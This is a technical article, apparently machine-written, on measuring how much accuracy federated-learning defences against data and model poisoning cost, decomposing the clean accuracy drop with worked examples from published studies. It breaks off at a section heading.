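# Clean accuracy drop as a measure of what a poisoning defence costs a federated model

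## How federated training is poisoned and defended

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The owners, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a central server, which combines them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its name. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses it to predict the next word, and WeBank, which uses it to predict credit risk.

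The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check their work. Some clients may poison the model by sending changes meant to spoil it. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, and they often score a defence by its clean accuracy drop, which is how far the accuracy of the defended model under attack falls below that of a model nobody attacked, measured on ordinary test data. The attack and most defences both act during the training round, so interpreting the drop takes some knowledge of that round.

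### One round of training

At the start of round $t$, the server picks $n$ of the $N$ clients and sends them the current global model, a list of numbers (parameters) written $\theta^t$. Each chosen client $k$ trains its copy for a few passes over its local data using stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps to reduce error. This produces slightly different parameters $\theta_k^t$, and the client sends the server its update, the difference $\Delta_k^t = \theta_k^t - \theta^t$.

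The server now needs an aggregation rule, a procedure for combining the $n$ updates into one. In federated averaging, the rule of McMahan and colleagues, this is a weighted mean. If client $k$ holds $d_k$ training examples and $S_t$ is the set of clients picked for the round, then

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{d_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} d_j}\, \Delta_k^t .$$

The factor $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. At $\eta = 1$ the new global model is the weighted average of the clients' models. (The original paper writes the sum over all clients in the federation, but only those picked report back, so here the weights of the picked clients add up to one.) Three clients with 100, 100 and 200 examples get weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If all clients hold the same number of examples, every weight is $1/n$. The server then picks clients for the next round.

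### Which clients, and which data

In cross-silo federated training, the clients are a few institutions, such as hospitals, typically between 2 and 100, and each usually takes part in every round. In cross-device training, the clients are phones or other devices, up to ten billion in principle. The server picks between 50 and 5,000 of them per round, for 500 to 10,000 rounds, and a phone will probably take part at most once in the training of a given model. These ranges come from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

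An attacker with a single client has less influence in a larger federation. One malicious hospital among ten supplies a tenth of the updates in every round, while one malicious phone among hundreds of millions has little effect. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the strongest published attacks assume the attacker controls up to 25% of clients, which for an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, would mean 250 million phones. A large federation is also harder to defend, because in cross-device training the server generally has no client identifiers and so has trouble recognising a banned client when it returns.

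Clients also hold different kinds of data. If the data is IID (independent and identically distributed), every client's examples look like a random draw from the pooled data of all clients. McMahan and colleagues expected phone data to be non-IID, because one person's usage does not represent everyone's. Data can be non-IID in several ways. Kangaroos may appear only in photos from one region, two people may write the same word with a different slant, or one client may have far more data than another. According to Avent and colleagues, most experiments simulate only uneven labels, by dividing a standard dataset among simulated clients by class. A "non-IID" result in a paper is therefore usually evidence about missing classes and provides little evidence about the other kinds of difference.

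### What attackers aim at

An untargeted poisoning attack aims to lower accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor attack causes errors only on inputs that carry a trigger or belong to a chosen group. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image model that labels green cars as birds. Such an attack barely changes accuracy over a whole test set, because hardly any of the test images are green cars. Avent and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" interchangeably, but Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish "targeted" attacks from two kinds of backdoor.

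Attackers also differ in what they alter. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data on some clients, for instance the labels, and lets the ordinary training program run. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself before it reaches the server. Model poisoning is at least as powerful, since bad data affects the server only by changing the update, and a defence that copes with arbitrary updates also copes with bad data. *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes model poisoning as mainly untargeted and data poisoning as typically targeted.

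Plain averaging comes with no guarantee against these attacks. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that when updates are combined by any weighted sum, a single client that can send anything it likes (a "Byzantine" client, in distributed computing) can move the result anywhere. This is a worst case, and Shejwalkar and colleagues dispute how much it matters in practice. They attacked plain averaging with the tiny shares of compromised clients that they consider realistic for phone networks, and concluded that it is highly robust. That seems generous, because in one of their own tests, on the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, model poisoning by one client in ten thousand reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%.

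### Families of defence

Most defences act on the updates at the server, before it combines them. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) found this when they surveyed 50 defence papers for *Decoding FL Defenses*, and their classification is a reasonable guide to the field.

Some defences remove whole updates. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, starts from the idea that honest updates lie close together. Suppose that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. The server gives each update a score,

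$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in C_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $C_i$ is the set of the $n-f-2$ updates closest to update $i$. It keeps the one update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. With ten clients and $f = 2$, each score adds up six squared distances, so an update far from everything else has no effect on the scores of the honest ones. Multi-Krum repeats the selection several times and averages the updates it has selected. FLDetector works on clients: the server computes a suspicion score for each of them and removes the suspicious ones from training.

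Other rules treat each update as a list of numbers, one per parameter, and combine the clients' values at each position separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value at each position. The trimmed mean drops the $m$ largest and $m$ smallest values at each position and averages the rest, so with ten clients and $m = 2$ it averages six values. The resulting list may match no client's update, since the values kept at different positions can come from different clients. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proved error bounds for both rules.

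Clipping keeps every client but limits how much each can change the model. The server measures the length (norm) of each update, shrinks any update longer than a threshold $\tau$ to length $\tau$, and averages all the updates. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) reported that clipping alone considerably limited known backdoor attacks. The threshold is hard to choose because a high one lets malicious updates through, while a low one slows or spoils the learning. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) describes this trade-off for clients that exchange updates directly, without a server, but it also applies when there is a server.

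Under a reweighting defence, the server weights each client's update by how trustworthy it appears. In FLTrust, the server computes a reference update from a small dataset of its own, then gives each client a trust score based on how similar the client's update is to the reference. FLTrust depends on the server's dataset being representative of the clients' data.

FedRecover repairs a model after training. Once an attack is discovered, the server uses stored models from earlier rounds to estimate what benign updates would have looked like, with the aim of restoring the model's performance. Khan and colleagues found no other defence of this kind in their survey.

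### Why an honest federation can lose accuracy

All these methods treat unusual updates as possibly malicious, or rely on someone else to do so. An update can be unusual because the client is malicious or because it has data that no other client has, and the server cannot look at the data to find out which.

For example, three wildlife stations might train a model together to name the animal in a photo. Stations A and B have photos of deer and foxes, while station C has photos of deer, foxes and lynxes. All three are honest and have the same number of photos. One of the model's parameters raises its score for "lynx". A and B never see a lynx, so their local training pushes this parameter down a little, and each sends −1. C sends +5. For simplicity, each station's number stands for its whole update.

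| Aggregation rule | Calculation | Combined update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−1 − 1 + 5) / 3 | +1 |
| Median | middle value of −1, −1, +5 | −1 |
| Trimmed mean, m = 1 | drop one −1 and the +5 | −1 |
| Krum, f = 0 | A and B score 0, C scores 36 | −1 |
| Clipping, τ = 1 | (−1 − 1 + 1) / 3 | −1/3 |

Only the plain average moves the model towards recognising lynxes; every other rule in the table moves it further away each round. Krum does this even when the server assumes that there are no attackers. Clipping with a threshold of 5 would do no harm here, but it would also let through any malicious update up to that size. FLTrust would perform poorly if the server's own photos contained no lynxes, because C's update would then point the opposite way from the reference. FedRecover does nothing until someone reports an attack. If they wrongly blame C, a repair that leaves out C's work also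 removes the model's ability to recognise lynxes.

The effect in the three-client, one-parameter example also appears in real training. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a model on handwritten digits with twenty honest workers, with some digits much rarer than others. When the workers' data differed, Krum and the median both ended below 90% accuracy, while plain averaging stayed near 99%. Karimireddy et al. attributed the gap to models that had learnt only the two or three most common digits. Larger batches of local data do not fix this, because they smooth out only chance differences between clients, and a class missing from a client's data is a systematic difference.

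The original guarantee for Krum does not cover non-IID data, because Blanchard and colleagues assumed in their proof that honest updates are independent draws from a single distribution. Karimireddy and colleagues reduce the accuracy loss by randomly dividing the updates into small groups, averaging within each group, and applying the robust rule to the averages. The averages resemble one another more than the raw updates do, so a rare class is less likely to look like an outlier every time. However, one malicious client now contaminates its whole group, so with groups of size $s$ the malicious share of the inputs can be up to $s$ times as large.

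A defence can lower clean accuracy even when all clients hold similar data. Krum uses one client's update and discards the work of the other $n-1$, which is the reason its inventors gave for a variant that averages several updates.

How much of this appears in a test score depends on the test set. If lynxes make up 4% of the test photos, never recognising one lowers a model's overall accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and a reader who sees only that overall figure would not know that the model fails on an entire class.

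Suppose now that station B is hostile, the server uses the median, and the model scores 6 points below one trained with plain averaging and no attack. The median's effect on lynxes may account for 4 of those points and B's attack for the other 2, or B may have caused nearly all of the loss. In the first case a gentler rule might help, but in the second it would probably make things worse. Anyone choosing a defence therefore needs to know how much accuracy the model loses, and how much of that loss comes from the defence rather than the attack.

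## Defining the drop and choosing the reference model

An experimenter trains the same model four times, once for each combination of defence or no defence and attack or no attack, to measure how much the defence and the attack each lower accuracy. Each run yields a clean test accuracy, the share of unmodified held-out test examples that the global model classifies correctly. "Clean" refers only to the test examples, since attackers may have poisoned the training.

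| Server's aggregation rule | Nobody attacks | Some clients attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | $U$ | $P$ |
| The defence | $U_D$ | $P_D$ |

### Splitting the drop

The clean accuracy drop is $U - P_D$, in percentage points. The two runs it compares differ in both the aggregation rule and the presence of attackers. The run in which the defence is on and nobody attacks separates the two effects:

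$$U - P_D = (U - U_D) + (U_D - P_D).$$

The first bracketed term is the defence cost, the accuracy lost to the defence when no client attacks. The second is the residual attack effect, the further accuracy lost when clients attack the defended model.

Suppose that in the wildlife example $U$ is 90% and $P_D$ is 84%. The experimenter trains the model again with the median in place and station B behaving honestly. If this run scores 86%, the median accounts for 4 points of the drop and the residual attack effect for 2. If it scores 89.5%, the median accounts for only half a point and the residual attack effect for 5.5.

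The run with an attack and no defence gives the undefended drop, $U - P$, and a second way of writing the same quantity:

$$U - P_D = (U - P) - (P_D - P).$$

If $P$ is 70%, the attack lowers an undefended model's accuracy by 20 points and the median recovers 14, which again leaves a loss of 6 points. The attackers in the two poisoned runs should control the same clients and have the same knowledge. They need not send the same updates, because the strongest attackers tailor their updates to the aggregation rule.

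### How an attack changes the defence

The equation always holds, but $U_D - P_D$ often isn't just the damage done by malicious updates that got past the defence, because a defence may discard different honest clients once an attack begins.

*FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) describes a common kind of filter. The server gives each client an error score, which is high when the client's model behaves unusually, and rejects every client whose score is above the average. Some clients always score above the average, so the filter wrongly rejects almost half of all clients when there is no attack.

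If ten honest clients have error scores of 1 through 10, the average is 5.5 and the filter rejects the five above it. If the three highest-scoring clients turn malicious and their scores jump to 50, the average rises to 17.8 and the filter rejects only those three. The defended model then learns from seven honest clients under attack, but from only five when there is no attack. $P_D$ could therefore be higher than $U_D$, which would make the residual attack effect negative even though the attackers contributed nothing useful.

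A filter that always removes a fixed number of updates has a similar problem. When nobody is attacking, all the updates it removes are honest, but under attack some or all of them may come from attackers. An attack can also cause a filter to remove more honest clients. Khan and colleagues designed an attack on FLDetector that made it remove honest clients as well as miss malicious ones.

For a defence that rejects whole clients, an experimenter can isolate the damage from malicious updates with one more run. The server records which honest clients the defence kept in each round of the attacked run, then trains again using only those clients' updates. The gap between this model and $P_D$ is a better estimate of the effect of the malicious updates that got past the defence. This method does not work for the median or the trimmed mean, which may use part of a client's update and ignore the rest.

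### Training on the honest clients alone

The model in the attacked run also has less data from honest clients to learn from. In most simulations, the experimenter divides a dataset among all the clients and then makes some of them malicious. The unattacked model learns from every client's data, but even with a perfect defence, the attacked model misses what the malicious clients would have contributed had they been honest.

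Ben Ghali and colleagues had this problem when they tested their own filter, FL-CLEANER, with 30% of clients malicious. They report that in the untargeted attacks they tried, the filter blocked every attacker and no honest client, yet the defended model was sometimes slightly less accurate than the unattacked one. They suggest this may be because the defended runs trained on only 70% of the data, while the unattacked run trained on all of it.

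A fifth run deals with this. Train with plain averaging on the honest clients alone, and call the clean test accuracy $H$. Then

$$U - P_D = (U - H) + (H - P_D).$$

$U - H$ is the value of the missing data, and $H - P_D$ is the shortfall that a better defence might remove. The distinction matters most when clients hold different classes. If the attacker in the wildlife example is station C, the honest stations cannot teach the model to recognise a lynx under any aggregation rule, so the defence does not cause the loss on lynx photos, which is up to 4 points.

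$H$ is therefore the fairer upper limit for judging a defence whenever the malicious clients hold data in the unattacked run. $U$ is still the right reference for an operator who wants to know the total loss in accuracy, because when a hospital turns hostile the model loses its useful data, and this harms patients no matter who is at fault.

Some attacks do not remove any honest data from the federation. *Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who registers new clients and has no training data. The honest clients are then the entire real federation, so a simulation sets the reference accuracy too high if its unattacked run gives the fake clients a share of the dataset.

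$H$ is not a strict upper limit. A client that mislabels only green cars may still send useful information about every other kind of image, and a defence that keeps some of that information while suppressing the rest of the client's update could produce a more accurate model than training without the client.

Khan and colleagues used honest-only training to test whether FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack, is worth using. To save communication, FedRecover requests exact updates from clients only in some rounds and estimates the rest. In one test with exact updates in 20% of rounds, it reached about 76% accuracy. Training from scratch with only the benign clients for 40 rounds, which requires the same amount of communication, reached about 80%. The comparison is fair because both methods need to know which clients are malicious. Comparing FedRecover with the poisoned model would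 not have revealed this shortfall.

### Names and formulas in the literature

Papers use many names for these quantities. In their survey of attacks and defences, *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2022) found that measures of success varied from paper to paper, and they listed the lack of a standard as an open problem.

Khan and colleagues use the term "attack impact" when discussing how much an attack hurts plain averaging, which corresponds to the undefended drop. Researchers who study backdoors, including Ben Ghali and colleagues, often refer to performance on the "main task" to separate ordinary classification from the attacker's hidden second task. "Main task accuracy" is clean test accuracy, so a fall in it is a clean accuracy drop if the reference is $U$. None of these terms specifies the reference model, so readers have to look for it in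 the experimental set-up.

The most confusing name is the one that Huang and colleagues use. They define

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{acc - acc_m}{acc} \times 100\%,$$

where $acc$ is the accuracy with neither attack nor defence and $acc_m$ is the highest accuracy the global model reaches at any point in the attacked run. In most other papers, an attack success rate is the share of trigger inputs that the model gives the attacker's label. Theirs is a relative accuracy loss, $(U - P_D)/U$, with $P_D$ read at its best round.

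The absolute drop and the relative loss can rank the same results in opposite orders. Huang and colleagues tested Multi-Krum against an attack in which malicious clients train on synthetic images designed to confuse the current global model. Accuracy fell from 82% to 52.6% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and from 50% to 24.6% on CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photos. The absolute drop is larger on Fashion-MNIST (29.4 points against 25.4), but the relative loss is larger on CIFAR-10 (50.8% against 35.9%).

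Neither formula corrects for guessing. Both datasets have ten equally common classes, so random guessing scores about 10%, and an attack on the CIFAR-10 model can remove at most about 40 points, or 80% of its accuracy. Huang and colleagues report a 75% loss on CIFAR-10 for an attack against the trimmed mean. This leaves an accuracy of 12.5%, so the attack has removed nearly all the accuracy the model gained from training. Absolute points are the better default because they are easier to interpret and add up properly in the decomposition, provided the paper also reports $U$.

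Taking the highest accuracy under attack hides any damage that comes later. Huang and colleagues say that their attack is weak in the first rounds, when the global model is too poor to guide it, and grows stronger as the model converges. Suppose a model would reach 82% accuracy without an attack, but under attack it climbs to 70% by round 40 and then falls to 30% by round 100. The best-round formula gives a loss of 14.6%, while using the last round gives 63.4%. The maximum makes sense for an operator who saves every model and has the clean validation data needed to identify the best one. An operator who deploys the final model gets 30% accuracy.

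A second problem with this score is that it attributes to the attack any accuracy lost to the defence itself. Against the median on CIFAR-10, four of the five attacks that Huang and colleagues tried scored between 50% and 53%. They note that the median does badly on this dataset with non-IID data even without an attack, but their main results include no run with the defence and no attack, which would show how badly. Under the fifth attack the median still reached 37% accuracy, so unless that attack somehow helped, $U_D$ was at least about 37% and the defence lowered accuracy by at most about 13 points. Under the strongest attack accuracy fell to 23.8%, a drop of 26.2 points, and the median itself may account for up to half of that drop.

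A different formula measures the share of the undefended drop that the defence recovers:

$$\frac{P_D - P}{U - P} = 1 - \frac{U - P_D}{U - P}.$$

The recovery score is 0 when the defence does no good, 1 when it restores the unattacked accuracy, and negative when it lowers accuracy further. Its weakness is that it depends on the attack as much as on the defence, as the right-hand side shows. A drop of 1 point is a recovery of 95% if the attack would have removed 20 points, but only 50% if it would have removed 2. The ratio becomes meaningless as $U - P$ approaches zero.

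Finally, some researchers average over time. Gong, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *AGRAMPLIFIER*, take the gap between unattacked accuracy $a_r$ and attacked accuracy $\hat a_r$ at each round $r$ of a monitoring period from $R_0$ to $R_1$, and average the gaps:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{R_1 - R_0 + 1} \sum_{r=R_0}^{R_1} (a_r - \hat a_r).$$

(They divide by $R_1 - R_0$, one less than the number of terms, which makes little difference over a long period.) They average because accuracy depends heavily on how long training has run, and averaging reduces the influence of irrelevant factors such as overfitting. Averaging also captures temporary damage that a final score would miss if the model recovered by the last round. In their experiments they often saw such damage as a "negative pulse", a sudden fall in accuracy soon after the attack began.

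The averaging period has to match the rounds under attack. Gong and colleagues start their attack at round 50 of 200. If an attack lowers accuracy by 8 points in every round from then on, an average over the last 150 rounds gives 8, but an average over all 200 gives 6. The definition also leaves open whether the defence is switched on in the unattacked run. $\mathcal{L}$ is an averaged residual attack effect if the defence is on in that run, and an averaged clean accuracy drop if it is off. Gong and colleagues score the accuracy loss without an attack separately, as "fidelity", and call resistance to attack "robustness".

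### FedRecover's results under each formula

Khan and colleagues tested FedRecover on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, with 20 of 100 clients malicious. They report the accuracy without an attack, after the attack, and after the repair. These can stand for $U$, $P$ and $P_D$ for now.

| Measure | Formula | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | $U$ | 92% | 75.2% |
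| Accuracy after attack | $P$ | 80% | 64% |
| Accuracy after repair | $P_D$ | 91% | 72.7% |
| Undefended drop | $U - P$ | 12 points | 11.2 points |
| Clean accuracy drop | $U - P_D$ | 1 point | 2.5 points |
| Relative loss | $(U - P_D)/U$ | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Share recovered | $(P_D - P)/(U - P)$ | 91.7% | 77.7% |

All three scores favour MNIST, but the gap looks larger in some than in others. The share recovered shows that FedRecover leaves a twelfth of the damage unrepaired on MNIST and more than a fifth on the other dataset. A reader who saw only the drops of 1 and 2.5 points might think it works about equally well on both. Huang and colleagues' formula would give the same values as the relative loss if the repaired models were at their best when Khan and colleagues measured them. An average over rounds would mean little here, since the repair comes after training.

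The three accuracies aren't enough to determine how much of the drop FedRecover itself causes. That also requires its accuracy after training without an attack. Khan and colleagues tested this case and found that FedRecover still failed to restore full accuracy on the harder datasets, FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, so the method itself causes part of the drop on those datasets.

The labels in the table may also be inaccurate. FedRecover used the trimmed mean for aggregation, and Khan and colleagues attacked a model trained that way. The 80% and 64% are therefore accuracies of a model that already had one defence, and the 92% and 75.2% probably are too. In that case, the scores measure what FedRecover adds to the trimmed mean. Plain averaging might have scored above 92% without an attack, and the drop from a true $U$ would then be more than 1 point.

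### Making the runs comparable

Every accuracy in the formulas should come from the same model, data and training schedule, with only the attack and the defence changed. Results on MNIST show how much the schedule matters. Khan and colleagues trained the models in the table with FedSGD, an older method in which each client sends a single gradient per round instead of training for a while first. The original FedRecover study also used FedSGD, over 2,000 rounds, and the attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. When Khan and colleagues switched to federated averaging and chose the settings carefully, accuracy reached 98% in 50 rounds and the same attack lowered it only to 96%. The faster method gave the attackers less time. Changing the training method reduced the damage from 15 percentage points to 2, a larger reduction than many defences achieve.

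Comparing models trained on different schedules would be even worse. The unattacked Fashion-MNIST model reached 87% with federated averaging, compared with 75.2% in the table. Comparing the repaired model's 72.7% with the 87% would give a drop of 14.3 points, of which 11.8 come from the slower training.

All runs should have the same number of rounds and the same tuning effort. If a researcher tries twenty learning rates for the defended model and one for the baseline, $U$ is too low and the drop too small. Published settings are not a safe substitute for tuning. Khan and colleagues could not reproduce the accuracy reported in the FedRecover study with its stated learning rate, so they used one ten times as high. Ben Ghali and colleagues ran rival defences with their inventors' parameters, which is a reasonable convention but may put a rival at a disadvantage on data it was not tuned for.

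Tuning should use validation data, and the test set should be kept for the final score. This is harder with defences that require the server to have a dataset. In *Fabricated Flips*, Huang and colleagues propose RefD, a defence that rejects updates whose predictions on a reference dataset look lopsided or uncertain. They used the full test set as the reference for their main results, and found no significant difference with a smaller set of 1,000 images. Even so, test images used to choose updates are no longer held out, and a separate reference set would avoid doubt about the final score.

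The experimenter should also decide which round or rounds to report before seeing the results. Average accuracy over the last ten rounds, say, is a sensible main score because it reflects the model an operator would deploy and varies less than accuracy in a single round. Plotting accuracy by round for the attacked and unattacked runs together shows any brief change or late collapse. If the experimenter also wants to report the best round, they should use validation data to choose it in every run.

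A one-point drop may be noise, and one source of noise is the limited size of the test set. A model with true accuracy $a$, tested on $n$ random examples, has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. Khan and colleagues kept about a twelfth of MNIST's 70,000 images for testing, which is about 5,800. For accuracies of 92% and 91%, the standard errors are 0.36 and 0.37 points. If the two errors were independent, a 95% interval for the difference would extend about one point either side, which is about the size of FedRecover's one-point drop on MNIST. Testing both models on the same images usually narrows the interval, since they tend to fail on the same difficult ones. But the published figures are rounded to whole numbers, so the unrounded drop could be anything from 0 to 2 points.

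The other source of variation is training itself. The random seed determines the model's starting parameters, how data is divided among clients, which clients are picked in each round and often which clients are malicious. Published results suggest that the resulting variation is not small. In one test on photos of cats and dogs, Gong and colleagues report an average loss of −4.69 points, so the attacked model did better than the unattacked one. The attack may have caused this by changing what the defence discarded, but if the result was due to chance, a positive loss of the same size could be too.

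Huang and colleagues, who average three runs, also found cases on CIFAR-10 where the attacked model defended with RefD was more accurate than the unattacked baseline. In one place they attribute this to randomness, and in another they say it suggests that RefD improves on plain averaging when data is non-IID. Either could be right. More seeds would test the first explanation, and a defended run without an attack would test the second.

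The remedy is to repeat all the runs with several seeds, using the same seed for the attacked and unattacked run in each pair. The drop is computed within each pair and then averaged. Suppose five seeds give drops of 0.2, 1.9, −0.4, 2.1 and 1.2 points. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 1.08, so the standard error is $1.08/\sqrt{5} = 0.48$. With five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, from −0.3 to 2.3 points. These runs are consistent with no drop or a drop of more than 2 points. Three seeds with the same mean and standard deviation would give an interval from −1.7 to 3.7 points.

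## Measuring the cost when nobody attacks

The defence cost, $U - U_D$, is the easiest part of the drop to measure because the experimenter does not have to choose an attack. It is also the part that an operator incurs in every training run, whether or not there is an attack.

Many defences need an estimate of how many clients are malicious, and in an unattacked run the true number is zero. With $m = 0$ the trimmed mean trims nothing, so it is the same as plain averaging and its clean accuracy drop is zero by construction. The operator of a real server does not know that nobody is attacking, so the experimenter should use the same defence settings as in the attacked run.

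### The 2021 figures

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared many rules without an attack. They divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images unevenly among 1,000 clients, picked 25 clients in each of 1,000 rounds, and trained VGG9, a small image-recognition network.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy, no attack | Defence cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6% | 0 |
| Clipping | 86.6% | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 0 |
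| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | 0.4 |
| Geometric median | 84.6% | 2.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| Bulyan | 81.1% | 5.5 |
| Krum | 46.9% | 39.7 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to select $n - 2f$ updates and then takes their trimmed mean.

The small accuracy drops in this table are uncertain. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the difference between two accuracies near 86% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and Multi-Krum's 0.4-point drop could be chance. The trimmed mean's zero drop may be an artefact. Shejwalkar and colleagues set $m$ to the number of compromised clients in the round. If they also did this when there were none, $m$ was zero and they compared plain averaging with itself. They also report each model's accuracy at its best round, which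 favours rules whose accuracy varies a lot between rounds, so the accuracy of Krum's final model may have been below 46.9%.

### Fewer updates, more noise

Suppose first that all clients hold similar data. Each honest update is then the ideal update plus a random error, because each client trains on a limited sample. If the errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, then averaging $k$ updates leaves an error with variance

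$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

Plain averaging over 25 clients gives an error variance of $\sigma^2/25$. Krum keeps only one update, so its error variance is up to 25 times as large, and the error itself is typically about five times as large. Krum chooses a central update, but this reduces the error little in a model with millions of parameters, because honest updates all tend to lie at about the same distance from their average.

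The other rules fall in between. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' version, Multi-Krum with no expected attackers averages 22 of the 25 updates, which raises the variance by only 14%. The median of many normally distributed values has about $\pi/2$ times the variance of their mean, so a median of 25 updates is about as accurate as an average of 16. These differences roughly match the order of the table. Each client held only about 50 images, so plain averaging drew on some 1,250 images per round and Krum on about 50, which helps explain the size of Krum's loss.

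A long training run partly removes this kind of noise, because the errors point in different directions in different rounds and tend to cancel. A smaller learning rate speeds up the cancelling. Picking more clients per round helps every rule that averages, but it doesn't help Krum much because Krum still keeps only one client's update.

### Unusual clients and lasting bias

When clients hold different data, robust rules make a second kind of error, which does not cancel out over rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues illustrate it with clients that each send +1 or −1. If eleven send +1 and ten send −1, the average is about 0.05, but the median is +1 and Krum must return either +1 or −1. If the same clients take part in every round, the median is +1 each time, so after a thousand rounds the model has moved a thousand steps in the direction opposite to nearly half the clients' updates.

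*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) calls such rules "middle-seeking" because they treat the tail of the distribution as outliers. In a federation with rare classes, those classes are in the tail. Filters that remove whole clients have a related problem. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* that removing clients can unbalance the labels among those that remain, and that weighting the remaining clients equally does not correct this.

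Karimireddy and colleagues' experiment with rare handwritten digits allows a rough split between the two kinds of error. They ran each rule on similar data and on differing data, and then repeated the second test with the updates averaged in random pairs first. These are the costs against plain averaging in the same test, in points:

| Rule | Similar data | Differing data | Differing data, in pairs |
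|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.8 | 8.9 | 5.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.1 | 18.4 | 3.2 |
| Geometric median | 0.2 | 16.2 | 1.4 |
| Centred clipping | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The accuracy drops in the column for similar data are mostly noise. The increase in the next column is mostly bias, which accounts for about 17 of the median's 18 points. Centred clipping, which shrinks updates that lie far from a reference such as the previous aggregate, keeps every client's update and caused no measurable drop in accuracy here.

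The median did worse than Krum, the opposite of their order in the 2021 table. This is probably because the median overrides the few clients that have rare digits in every round, while Krum sometimes happens to pick one of them. Krum's results varied much more between runs, by nearly 5 points either way, which fits this explanation.

Karimireddy and colleagues note that the same collapse can occur even when workers have similar data, if each worker computes its update from a single example. Each example shows one digit, so most updates come from common digits and the median discards the rest.

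An experimenter can use the same approach on any defence by shuffling the data so that all clients hold similar samples, then measuring $U - U_D$ again. The part of the drop that disappears came from differences between clients, and the rest is noise. Training for longer is another check, since a drop that stays the same after twice as many rounds is probably bias.

The theory supports this. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a convergence bound for rules that meet their definition of robustness. The bound's noise term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, but another term, $c\,\delta\,\zeta^2$, stays constant as $T$ grows. Here $\delta$ is the share of malicious clients that the rule must tolerate, $\zeta^2$ measures how much honest clients differ, and $c$ depends on the rule.

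### A limit that applies to every rule

A cleverer rule cannot avoid this problem entirely. Suppose eight clients send 0 and two send 10. If all ten are honest, the right answer is their average, 2. If the two that sent 10 are malicious, the right answer is 0. The server sees the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both and will be wrong by at least 1 in one of them.

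Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turn this kind of argument into a general lower bound. Let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be the training loss of client $i$, and $\mathcal{L}_H$ the average loss over the set $H$ of honest clients. They assume that $\mathcal{L}_H$ is smooth and strongly convex, which means roughly that it is bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least $\mu$. They also limit how far the honest clients' gradients (the slopes of their losses) may differ:

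$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta) \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta) \rVert^2 .$$

$G$ covers the disagreement that remains even at the best model, and $B$ covers disagreement that grows as the model moves away from it. Suppose that a training algorithm guarantees a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum of $\mathcal{L}_H$, whichever $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. If $G > 0$ and $0 < f < n/2$, this is possible only when

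$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n - (2 + B^2)f}\cdot G^2 .$$

With 100 clients and $B = 1$, the middle fraction is 10/70 for $f = 10$ and 20/40 for $f = 20$, so doubling the number of attackers makes the guaranteed error at least 3.5 times as large. No guarantee is possible when a third of the clients are attackers. The formula does not include the number of rounds.

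The bound does not prove that every defence makes the model worse when nobody attacks. Plain averaging does not, but it guarantees nothing under attack. The theorem is also about worst-case training loss, which does not translate into points of test accuracy, and it applies to strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have.

If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, all their gradients vanish at the best model and $G$ is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the optimum despite attackers, provided the clients do not differ too much away from it. Bias should therefore matter less for large models on easy data. However, the theorem covers only aggregation rules that stay close to the average, which excludes the plain median.

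### Whether the 2021 order still holds

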